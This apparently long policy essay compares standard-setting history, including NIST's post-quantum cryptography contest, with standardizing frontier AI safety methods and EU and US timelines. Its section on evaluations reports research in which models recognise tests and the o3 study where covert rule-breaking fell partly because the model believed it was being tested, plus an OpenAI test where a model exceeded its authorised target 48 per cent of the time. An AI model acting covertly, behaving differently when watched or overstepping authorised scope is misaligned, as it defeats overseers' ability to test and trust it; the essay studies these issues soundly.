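Address translation is one converter. Paul David and Julie Ann Bunn (1988) studied an older one in *The Economics of Gateway Technologies and Network Evolution*. Early American power companies supplied direct current, which they could not send far economically. In the late 1880s, rivals began to offer alternating current, which they could send farther. The rotary converter turned alternating current into direct current, so a company could build a large, distant alternating-current station and keep supplying its existing customers, whose motors needed direct current. This kept those customers from becoming David's "angry orphans" and helped alternating current win.

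It also kept the old system in use for a very long time. New York's electricity company ended its last direct-current service only in 2007. Egyedi adds that converters make systems more complicated and may lose some functions.

An imperfect converter can even leave users worse off. In Choi's model, suppose A is better than B by 4.2, compatibility is worth 1 to each user, and switching costs 5. Without a converter, the user of B switches and gains 0.2, while the user of A gains 1, for a total of 1.2. With a free converter that supplies half the benefit of compatibility, the user of B gains 0.5 by staying put, more than the 0.2 from switching. Nobody switches, and the total gain is only 1.0. Farrell and Saloner (1992) likewise found that imperfect converters can reduce total welfare. So a converter is most useful while people are still comparing technologies, and may do harm once they know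 which is better.

### A contest for post-quantum cryptography

An open competition is a way to organise the experiments before anyone has to adopt the result. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used one to choose replacements for the older methods of public-key cryptography, which strangers on the internet use to agree on secret keys and sign documents. Those methods depend on problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time but a large quantum computer could.

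Practical quantum computers were "yet to be built" when NIST asked for proposals, according to C4ISRNET's *NIST wants help with quantum resistant public key cryptography* (2016). NIST started anyway because someone can record encrypted messages today and read them once those computers exist, and because replacing cryptography takes years. The cryptographer Michele Mosca combined the two reasons in an inequality. If *x* is the number of years that information must stay secret, *y* the years needed to change systems, and *z* the years until practical quantum computers arrive, there is a problem whenever x + y > z. If records must stay secret for 10 years and the changeover takes 8, the work has to start at least 18 years before quantum computers arrive.

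By the three earlier questions, a post-quantum standard is like one for faster Ethernet. Both are anticipatory, both have competing designs, and in both cases users are already committed to something older.

The 2016 notice from NIST (2016) invited nominations from "any interested party" and pointed to published criteria. Alagic, Apon and colleagues (2022), in *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization*, give the dates and numbers up to 2022:

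| Date | Stage | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Public call | |
| November 2017 | Deadline | 82 submitted |
| December 2017 | First round | 69 accepted |
| January 2019 | Second round | 26 |
| July 2020 | Third round | 15 |
| July 2022 | Decision | 4 chosen, 4 kept for more study |
| August 2024 | Final standards | 3 published |

Security came first among the criteria, followed by cost and then by qualities such as simplicity. NIST stated the security goal as a performance requirement. To reach the lowest of five categories, the best attack on a candidate had to require more computing resources than breaking AES-128, a widely used cipher, by trying every key. Submitters could use any mathematics they liked. The final standards, by contrast, specify the design exactly, because two computers have to do the same calculation to agree on a key.

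NIST posted every submission online, and cryptographers around the world tried to break them. In the third round, an attack on the signature scheme GeMSS recovered the secret key and undermined the principles of its design. Rainbow, one of three signature finalists, lost so much security that an attack on its smallest version became practical, and NIST dropped both schemes.

A candidate called SIKE, which was attractive for its small keys, lasted longer. It relied on a hard problem about maps between elliptic curves, which no other candidate used. In July 2022 NIST kept it for a fourth round, saying that it "seems promising but needs further study". NIST was concerned that SIKE's stronger versions fell slightly short of their security categories, because earlier estimates had assumed that an attacker would have less memory than was realistic. It also said that some attacks used extra information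 that the two parties exchange in the underlying protocol, but that none of these affected SIKE.

On 30 July, less than four weeks later, a member of NIST's public forum posted a link to a paper by Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven, who had found a way to use that extra information. Their program broke the smallest proposed version of SIKE in about 62 minutes on a single processor core, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (Doge Protocol, 2022). The strongest version took about 20 hours, according to *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022). The protocol underneath SIKE had survived since 2011.

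NIST had not chosen SIKE as a standard, so nothing had to be withdrawn. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare had tried it on some real web connections, but paired it with an older method so that a break in SIKE alone would not expose anyone's data.

In August 2024 NIST published three standards. ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, both use structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. SLH-DSA, also for signatures, uses hash functions, which turn data into a short fingerprint. Its signatures are large and slow to make, but a breakthrough in attacking lattices would not affect it. In March 2025 NIST chose HQC, which is based on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM. In Choi's terms, NIST wanted backups whose values were weakly correlated with those of the main choices.

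### What made the contest possible

NIST could run the contest this way because it had a precise goal and anyone could check a successful attack. Castryck and Decru published their code, and within about a week another group had rewritten the attack in different software, as NCC Group's *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* describes. Others could therefore confirm the attack without relying on the attackers' reputation or a concession from SIKE's designers.

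As with GSM's prototypes, the trials also didn't require anyone to give up compatibility, because people tested the candidates while everyone kept using the old methods. NIST hadn't entered a design itself, so it had no reason to hold out for one, as a firm on a standards committee might. It judged that three similar lattice schemes for agreeing on keys all performed acceptably and expected to pick at most one, a choice that a committee of their sponsors could have argued about for years.

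Even with these advantages, the test had weak points. Alagic and colleagues describe disagreements over how to measure the resources an attack needs, such as how to compare a quantum operation with an ordinary one or how to account for memory. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green writes that people can verify a full attack by running the code, while a modest speed-up may need a formal proof, and experts still have to check that it proves the right statement.

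A contest can show that a design is bad, but it can only gradually increase confidence that a design is good. The 15 candidates that reached the third round had already survived two rounds of scrutiny, yet three of them, GeMSS, Rainbow and SIKE, fell to serious attacks within about two years.

NIST therefore kept looking. In 2026 it moved nine more signature schemes into the third round of a separate contest (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*). One of them was HAWK. That July, Anthropic researchers used an AI model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, as reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

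In November 2026 Anthropic also released a new quantum attack on the kind of structured lattice behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A group of outside cryptographers assessed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Against the actual standards, the attack needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already far out of reach. Breaking even the smallest versions with it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. But the attack shows that the standards' security would grow more slowly than people believed if NIST scaled them up in a certain way, and the group expects others to improve it. The group recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and standardizing more of them even if they are somewhat less efficient.

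### The equipment already in place

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms. They said that the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

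Because NIST had started early to prepare for quantum computers, the replacement was ready when AI models found another problem with the old methods. This was partly luck, since the new weaknesses could have been in lattice-based methods.

Having a replacement ready did not mean people were using it. More than two years after NIST published the standards, the two companies still had to bring their own changeover forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that an executive order earlier in 2026 had moved the deadline for US federal agencies from 2035 to 2030.

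The changeover is easier because internet protocols such as TLS, which protects web connections, let two computers negotiate which algorithm to use instead of requiring a particular one. Alagic and colleagues reported that the lattice finalists could replace the older methods in common protocols with little or no loss of performance. But a signature made with Dilithium, the basis of ML-DSA, doesn't fit into a single internet packet, so some applications need more than a simple substitution.

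On 2 December the US National Security Agency advised operators of national security systems to list the public-key algorithms they use and to decide what to do about equipment they can't update. According to Otto, the advice treats the ability to replace an algorithm as no less important than its strength. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. Its owners can't benefit from a revised standard until they replace it.

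## Which frontier AI safety methods are ready to be standardized

Few checks on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, give results as clear as a successful attack in NIST's cryptography contest. Developers use a growing number of procedures to find, measure or reduce a model's risks. Four of these safety methods are candidates for standards: tests for dangerous abilities, ability thresholds that trigger safeguards, safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), and thresholds for the computing power used in training.

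### From telephones to safety tests

Two AI companies choosing between safety methods are in much the same position as the two users in Choi's model, and most of the model's terms apply to them.

| In the economic model | For frontier AI safety |
|---|---|
| Technologies A and B | Two safety methods, such as two tests for the same danger |
| Value of a technology, unknown until someone uses it | How much a method reduces risk |
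| Compatibility benefit (Δ) | Comparable results, mutual recognition and a common floor |
| Switching cost (*s*) | Retraining staff, rewriting policies and laws, repeating old tests |
| Correlation (ρ) | How far two methods share the same blind spots |
| Installed base | Companies, laws and past results that already depend on a method |

The compatibility benefit has three parts. If developers run the same test in the same way, customers and regulators can compare their models. If countries recognise each other's results, a developer doesn't have to repeat every test for every market. And a common minimum requirement stops developers from gaining an advantage by skimping on safety, much as a minimum strength requirement stops weak bolts from driving strong ones off the market.

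The first two parts are modest. Two companies can use different safety tests and their products will still work, so safety methods resemble reactor designs more than telephones. That favours trying several methods. The common floor is harder to value because many of the people it protects aren't customers of either company.

### Where the comparison fails

In Choi's two-period model, a technology is worth the same in both periods, but the value of a safety method depends on the AI models people apply it to, and those change during the trial. A hacking test that separates dangerous models from harmless ones this year may no longer do so next year if every new model passes it. The results of a trial can therefore be out of date before a committee writes them into a standard. This makes waiting for better knowledge less useful, but it also makes committing to today's method for years riskier.

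The users in Choi's model also bear the results of their own choices, whereas much of the harm from a bad safety method falls on outsiders. Suppose a trial shows that method A prevents 10 more units of harm than method B. Switching costs 5, and using the same method is worth 0.5 to each company. A company using B that bore all the harm would gain 10.5 from switching, which is more than the cost, so it would switch. If it bore only a fifth of the harm, it would gain 2.5 and would keep B despite the trial's result. Outsiders have the most to gain from a good trial, but only if someone with authority has promised to require the better method.

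A third difference is that a bolt behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, while an AI model may learn to recognise a test and behave differently, even if nobody intended it to. Volkswagen's cars also behaved differently during emissions tests, but that was because engineers had written software to detect the tests.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real exchange, so guessing scores 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a group of people scored 0.92.

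A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes what the model does. The same year, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI to train OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent across 26 tests. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it was probably being tested, and experiments showed that this belief made covert actions rarer. The researchers could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. A committee should therefore treat bad behaviour in a test as strong evidence of a problem, and good behaviour as much weaker evidence of safety.

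### Eighteen months is five doublings

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their progress by time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an AI system should succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

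If the trend holds, the horizon will double five times, a 32-fold rise, between editions of a standard that a committee revises every 18 months. The internet's proposed standards took 774 days on average in Simcoe's data, long enough for seven doublings, or a more than hundredfold rise.

A 32-fold rise in time horizon does not always reflect the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of human time, so the problem mostly affects comparisons with models from several years ago.

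The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how METR accounts for the time tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months of progress at the current pace. A standards committee could safely use the trend to decide how often to meet, but a pass mark would depend on the horizons themselves.

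The level may be further off for ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer and investor Naam (2026), compares METR-based extrapolations with horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal tasks. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because real work is messier than a benchmark, but a 33-fold gap equals about 18 months of progress on METR's trend.

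Part of the gap may come from the choice of tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that faster progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies can easily train models to improve. Tests are also easiest to standardize in those subjects. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR recently added tasks that need judgment, including one that asked models to design AI evaluations for METR's own use. METR's staff judged none of the results good enough to use, although Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came close. A standard made only of automatically scored tests would miss this kind of ability, which matters for predicting when AI could do safety research or AI development unaided.

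### What a 2025 standard would have frozen

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, measures ability rather than danger, but its history shows that any test named in a standard can quickly become too easy. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest set of problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. A few months later, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro scored 13 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent (rounded to 98 in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*).

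If a committee had decided in July 2025 that solving half of Tier 4 was a sign of exceptional ability, that threshold would have stopped separating the leading models within about 14 months. The committee would also have standardized a faulty test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. The corrected version, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, followed in June and addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. The 5 and 97.6 per cent scores therefore come from different versions of the test.

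The test's funding and access arrangements would also have become part of the standard. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and, at the time of GPT-5 Pro's test, had access to 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch held back the other 20 to check whether that access made a difference.

Replacing a saturated test with a harder one may produce a test that is too hard to distinguish between models. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five AI systems on 68 unsolved problems from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 per cent), and the other four systems solved none. A pass mark is useful only if some models fall on each side of it, and mathematics tests have been going from too hard to too easy in little more than a year.

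METR's own tasks changed just as much. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could get credit without doing the work (METR, 2026). The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, while one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. If a standard had required extra safeguards above three hours, GPT-5 would have passed that threshold even though the model had not changed. A standard tied to the original tasks would have kept their faults, while one tied to the current version would have let METR change companies' obligations by editing a task list.

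Even the revised set was soon too easy. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) described it as nearly saturated. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the exact number literally. Harder tasks are expensive to add because people must be timed doing them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

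### Four candidates

The earlier test for when to set a standard depends on whether the technology is in use, whether rival designs exist and whether users are committed. For safety methods, the third criterion should instead be whether anyone has checked the method against what models go on to do or help people do, because companies can commit to a method that doesn't work.

| Method | In use? | Rival versions? | Checked against outcomes? |
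|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Yes | Many | Only in places |
| Capability thresholds | Yes, by leading developers | One set per developer | No |
| Safety cases | Yes in older industries, early for AI | Several, with a dispute over the basic approach | Not for AI, and mixed elsewhere |
| Training-compute thresholds | Yes, in law | Different levels and counting rules | As a guide to ability, but not to harm |

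#### Dangerous-capability tests

These tests are meant to show whether a model can do something harmful, such as attack a computer network or help a novice make a weapon. Some concern less direct risks. In September 2026, METR (2026) published its assessment of whether Claude Opus 5.5 could dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR had access to the model for 10 business days and used five tasks, one of which was a race to train a small language model on a limited budget. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could review and edit METR's summary. METR approved the final text.

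The tests are in regular use, but each company negotiates the terms. Scores also depend heavily on the set-up. On a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the test organiser's standard software and 99.9 per cent with an adapter for the developer's own system, according to EconoTimes (2026).

Checking a test against outcomes is harder still. In 2025, Götting and colleagues released a test of 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 44 per cent. This is good evidence that o3 could answer difficult laboratory questions, but it doesn't show that a novice with o3 could do the laboratory work, which also takes practice, materials and patience. Nobody can check the test against real attacks, so the best available check would be a trial in which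 novices attempt harmless versions of the work with and without a model's help.

A few tests are based on past failures. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, OpenAI wrote a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Because the test imitates a real failure, it is more likely than most to be valid. But OpenAI built both the test and Astra, and outsiders can't tell from the score of zero whether Astra would behave as well in a situation that OpenAI hadn't thought of.

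#### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. By 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had them but worded them differently, so a model could cross one company's threshold and not another's. In April 2025, OpenAI's framework measured a model's help with biological weapons against what people could do using the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's policy at that time concerned whether a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training. Google DeepMind's framework considered the additional harm expected at a severe scale.

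Thresholds should last longer than tests because they describe an outcome. "Significant help for a novice" meant much the same in 2026 as in 2025, even though the tests that might detect it had changed. The weakness is in using test results to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold, though it hadn't established that it had. OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent two months later. Both decisions seem sensible, but they rested on the companies' judgment about uncertain evidence. A company in more of a hurry could have read the same results differently. Outside testers don't necessarily settle the question either. METR wrote that it did not intend its work on Opus 5.5 to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

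#### Safety cases

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries with dangerous equipment followed. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, welcome the interest but argue that the AI versions have left out much of what makes safety cases work.

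Engineers traditionally start a safety case at the design stage and keep revising it until the system goes out of service. AI safety cases mostly justify releasing a model that is already finished. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, with testing as only one step. They also criticise a framework that supports the claim "this AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack" with evidence alone. A safety case is supposed to include an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

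One influential paper suggests turning safety-case arguments into hard rules once people agree on them. A regulator could check a rule much more quickly than a long argument. But Feakins and colleagues object that a safety case has to change with the system and its setting, so a fixed version would no longer serve its purpose.

Safety cases also have a mixed record in older industries. A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, shortly after specialists had completed its safety case. An official review in 2009 found that they had missed serious hazards, partly because they had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Safety engineers call this sort of document "paper safety". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to safety cases for AI on related grounds, arguing that developers should collect evidence instead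 of building a case for a conclusion.

A standard could specify what a safety case must contain without prescribing its argument. ISO already publishes such a standard for assurance cases, the broader category that includes safety cases.

#### Training-compute thresholds

Some laws apply extra duties to models whose training used more than a certain number of arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25, and a California law of 2025 sets it at 10^26. Counting these operations is the easiest of the four methods to standardize. A developer can estimate the total before training begins, and a model can't lower it by doing badly on purpose. Committees would still have to agree on what to count, such as whether to include the computing used to generate training data.

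A training threshold of 10^25 operations is a rough guide to a model's ability, and it becomes less accurate every year. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model trained with 10^25 operations could match one that needed nearly five times as many 18 months earlier. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. By outside estimates, its training used less than 10^25 operations. Models can also improve by using more computing power on each answer, which a training threshold doesn't count.

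A compute threshold is ready to be standardized as a way to decide which developers must do the more expensive checks. It can't replace those checks, and whoever sets the threshold needs a quick way to change it.

### What a committee could fix now

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sorts unsolved problems by cause. Some exist because scientists haven't agreed, some because new safety practices conflict with established risk management, and some because organisations aren't carrying out what people already agree on. A standard can help most with the last kind, but where scientists haven't agreed, it can do little except record one side's opinion.

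Vocabulary is a good thing to standardize first. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most AI risk standards predate frontier AI and deal with narrower systems, so some of their terms fit frontier AI badly. A definition can also stay the same when the tests change. METR, for example, kept its definition of a time horizon while it changed the tasks used to measure it.

Reporting formats could come next, since several of the results above are hard to interpret without details that developers don't always give. A standard report could list:

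- the exact model, the software around it, and whether its safeguards were on
- the number of attempts and the budget (GPT-5 Pro solved 13 per cent of Tier 4 in one run, but 17 per cent if a problem counts as solved in either of two)
- whether testers measured the time that people need or estimated it (METR had measured only 5 of its 31 longest tasks)
- who paid for the test, who saw the answers beforehand, and who could edit the report

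None of these items depends on which test the developer uses, and neither does documentation about what a model is for and how people might misuse it. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers use such documents unevenly, and most organisations don't list possible misuses systematically.

Incident records, unlike tests, become more useful with age. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026), a report by insurers, academics and AI company staff, calls for a shared incident database and a standard way to classify incidents. It also calls for governments to add a voluntary, anonymous reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation. Such records would also help with the question that all four methods answer badly, because researchers could check which tests had given warning of which incidents, but only if companies had recorded the incidents in the same way.

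*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how more than 20 experts from industry, government and other organisations ranked measures to protect AI systems. They placed incident and information sharing second in importance. They placed specifications for red-teaming, in which hired experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, second for cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, and the paper discloses that the company might benefit. A red-teaming specification still has merit if it covers the skills, time and access that the attackers need, because a fixed list of attacks would quickly go out of date.

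Specific tests and pass marks are not ready to be standardized. They have changed the most since 2025, and nobody has properly checked them against outcomes.

### The case against waiting for pass marks

This division postpones the part of a standard that protects outsiders, the requirement to act on bad results. Without that requirement, a company could use the right vocabulary, complete every report, record every incident and still release a dangerous model. Careful companies may also lose business to careless ones, because only that requirement sets a common minimum.

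If tests go out of date within a year or two, a committee that waits for a mature test will never have one. Trout and colleagues make a similar point about insurance. Insurers usually offer limited cover, collect data on losses and then offer more, but AI changes too quickly for past losses to predict future ones. They suggest using performance test results instead of past losses.

The choice of format affects later practice, although supporters of waiting tend to assume it is neutral. If an incident form has no place for near misses, nobody will count them, and years of records in one format make it harder to switch to a better one.

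The objection is right about the floor and makes a strong case for requiring some action now, but it is a weaker argument for marks that certify a model as safe. A model that recognises a test has more reason to hide a dangerous ability than to fake one, so a high score is stronger evidence of a dangerous ability than a low score is of its absence. Similarly, in NIST's contest, one successful attack on SIKE outweighed years of failed ones. A committee could therefore set a score above which a developer must add safeguards long before it could set one below which a developer may skip them.

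Such a trigger would still fail in predictable ways. Faulty questions can cause correct answers to be marked wrong, making the trigger fire too late. Once every new model exceeds the score, the trigger no longer distinguishes between them, and developers will press the committee to raise the score whether or not the danger has fallen. An expiry date would force the committee to review the score, but if reviews came every 18 months, the models would go through another five doublings before each one.

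## How AI safety standards are being timed

Lawmakers, standards bodies and AI companies are setting AI safety standards before mature tests exist. The European Union asked for formal AI standards in 2023, before it passed its AI law, while companies began publishing their own safety rules. In December 2026 the White House set dates by which six of those companies must have minimum standards in place.

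### Europe's standards for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. The Act sets out what these systems must achieve, such as allowing human oversight, and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. Systems that meet those standards are presumed to comply with the Act. The EU has written product law this way since 1985.

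This arrangement makes the law depend on JTC 21, the joint AI committee that CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, set up in June 2021. The Commission asked for standards in May 2023, more than a year before the EU published the final Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline. It also reports that the Commission revised its request that June and extended the deadline to August, which they missed too.

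In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, partly because the standards weren't ready. The amendment delayed duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to December 2027. It delayed duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

EN 18286 became the first harmonised standard in October 2026, when the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). It covers quality management, meaning how a company that provides AI systems organises its work. The committee was still developing the other standards, including those for the AI systems themselves.

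The original deadline was probably never realistic. It allowed 23 months, but a European standard takes six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). At that pace, standards requested in May 2023 would be ready in May 2029, after both of the new dates. The committee also spent its first year drafting for a law whose text was still changing, and the request that matched the final Act came two months after the first deadline. EN 18286 took 41 months, which was faster than average but still too late for the Act.

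In October 2026 the Commission proposed to cut the average from six years to four. The proposal would set clearer deadlines, let other standards organisations contribute when a need is urgent, and allow companies to use interim outputs as evidence that they comply. It also clarifies when the Commission can use "common specifications" because a full standard isn't ready. Parliament and the member states still have to approve it.

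Four years would have been barely enough time for the high-risk standards, which would have arrived in May 2027, seven months before the first duties begin. It would be very slow for frontier AI, because at the pace METR reported in November 2026, the length of task that models can complete would double about 13 times in that time. Interim outputs could help, but companies that have built to one may resist later changes, as happened with the draft Wi-Fi standard.

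Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, doubts that the postponement solved anything. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment mostly delayed those demands without changing them. Someone who supports the demands could still accept part of this criticism, because if the remaining standards are late again, the EU will have to choose between enforcing duties without them and postponing a second time.

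### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The group objected that JTC 21 doesn't publish its members' names or the minutes of its working groups, and claimed that big technology companies dominate the committee's work.

In its reply, the European Commission described standard-setting as a private activity that runs on consensus. Seven of its officials follow the committee as observers, and about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025. They may not write the technical content. The Commission also told the group that it held no documents showing which organisations the experts work for.

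In its decision of 25 November 2026, summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman found no maladministration but suggested ways for the Commission to push the standards bodies towards more transparency.

This secrecy makes it hard to explain the delay. Simcoe could show that commercial conflict slowed the internet's standards because the IETF publishes every draft and its email lists. Nobody outside JTC 21 can do the same analysis, so the missed deadlines might reflect disputes between companies, a shortage of experts or the difficulty of the subject. The complaint about large companies is equally hard to confirm or reject.

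### A code in place of a standard

The EU has a Code of Practice for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for them. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code between autumn 2024 and July 2025, with comments from more than a thousand participants. They finished about two months late, but in less than a quarter of the time that EN 18286 took.

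*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) summarises the safety part of the Code, which applies to the most capable models. A developer that signs must write a safety framework before releasing such a model. The framework must sort models into risk tiers by capability, with at least one tier that no current model has reached, and name "trigger points" for further tests. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It mostly leaves the choice of tests to the developer, which seems sensible because tests go out of date quickly.

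Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they meet their obligations under the Act, and other developers have to show this another way. But the Code doesn't give the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would. The Code gained some force on 2 August 2026, when the EU's rules for these models became enforceable (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

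The Commission can also make the Code more specific without reopening it. Under one commitment, developers decide who is responsible for four parts of managing risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The wording leaves open what each of these involves in practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) compared the wording with practice in other safety-critical industries and turned it into a detailed checklist.

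The Code could also become more binding. In February 2026, the European Ombudswoman opened an inquiry into how the Commission will decide whether to adopt it through an implementing act (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*, 2026). Companies signed the Code voluntarily, but adoption would give it general validity across the EU, so it would also apply to companies that refused to sign.

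### American drafts and promises

In 2023, President Biden signed an order telling NIST to write guidelines promoting standardization for safe and trustworthy AI. In January 2025, the Trump administration revoked the order and told agencies to rescind what they had done under it (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025, *Aiming for AI Interoperability*).

NIST kept working on standards, though in a more modest role. In 2025 it started a pilot project on "zero drafts". Staff collect comments from anyone interested, write a preliminary text, and hand it to a standards body, which follows its usual consensus procedure. Early topics included how to document models and datasets, and how to test AI systems. A zero draft should save a committee the months it would take to write a first text, but it won't shorten the later arguments between firms.

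In June 2025 the Commerce Department also renamed NIST's US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers and helps develop voluntary standards, but it cannot require companies to follow them.

The White House then went to the companies directly. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a one-page accord, which President Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the signatories promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including evaluation by outsiders and supervision by an independent board. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but called it only "a start".

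The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published these, as listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own model-safety team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a roadmap for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring in minimum internal standards for those controls, and try to have independent board members meet to check whether it is keeping to the accord |

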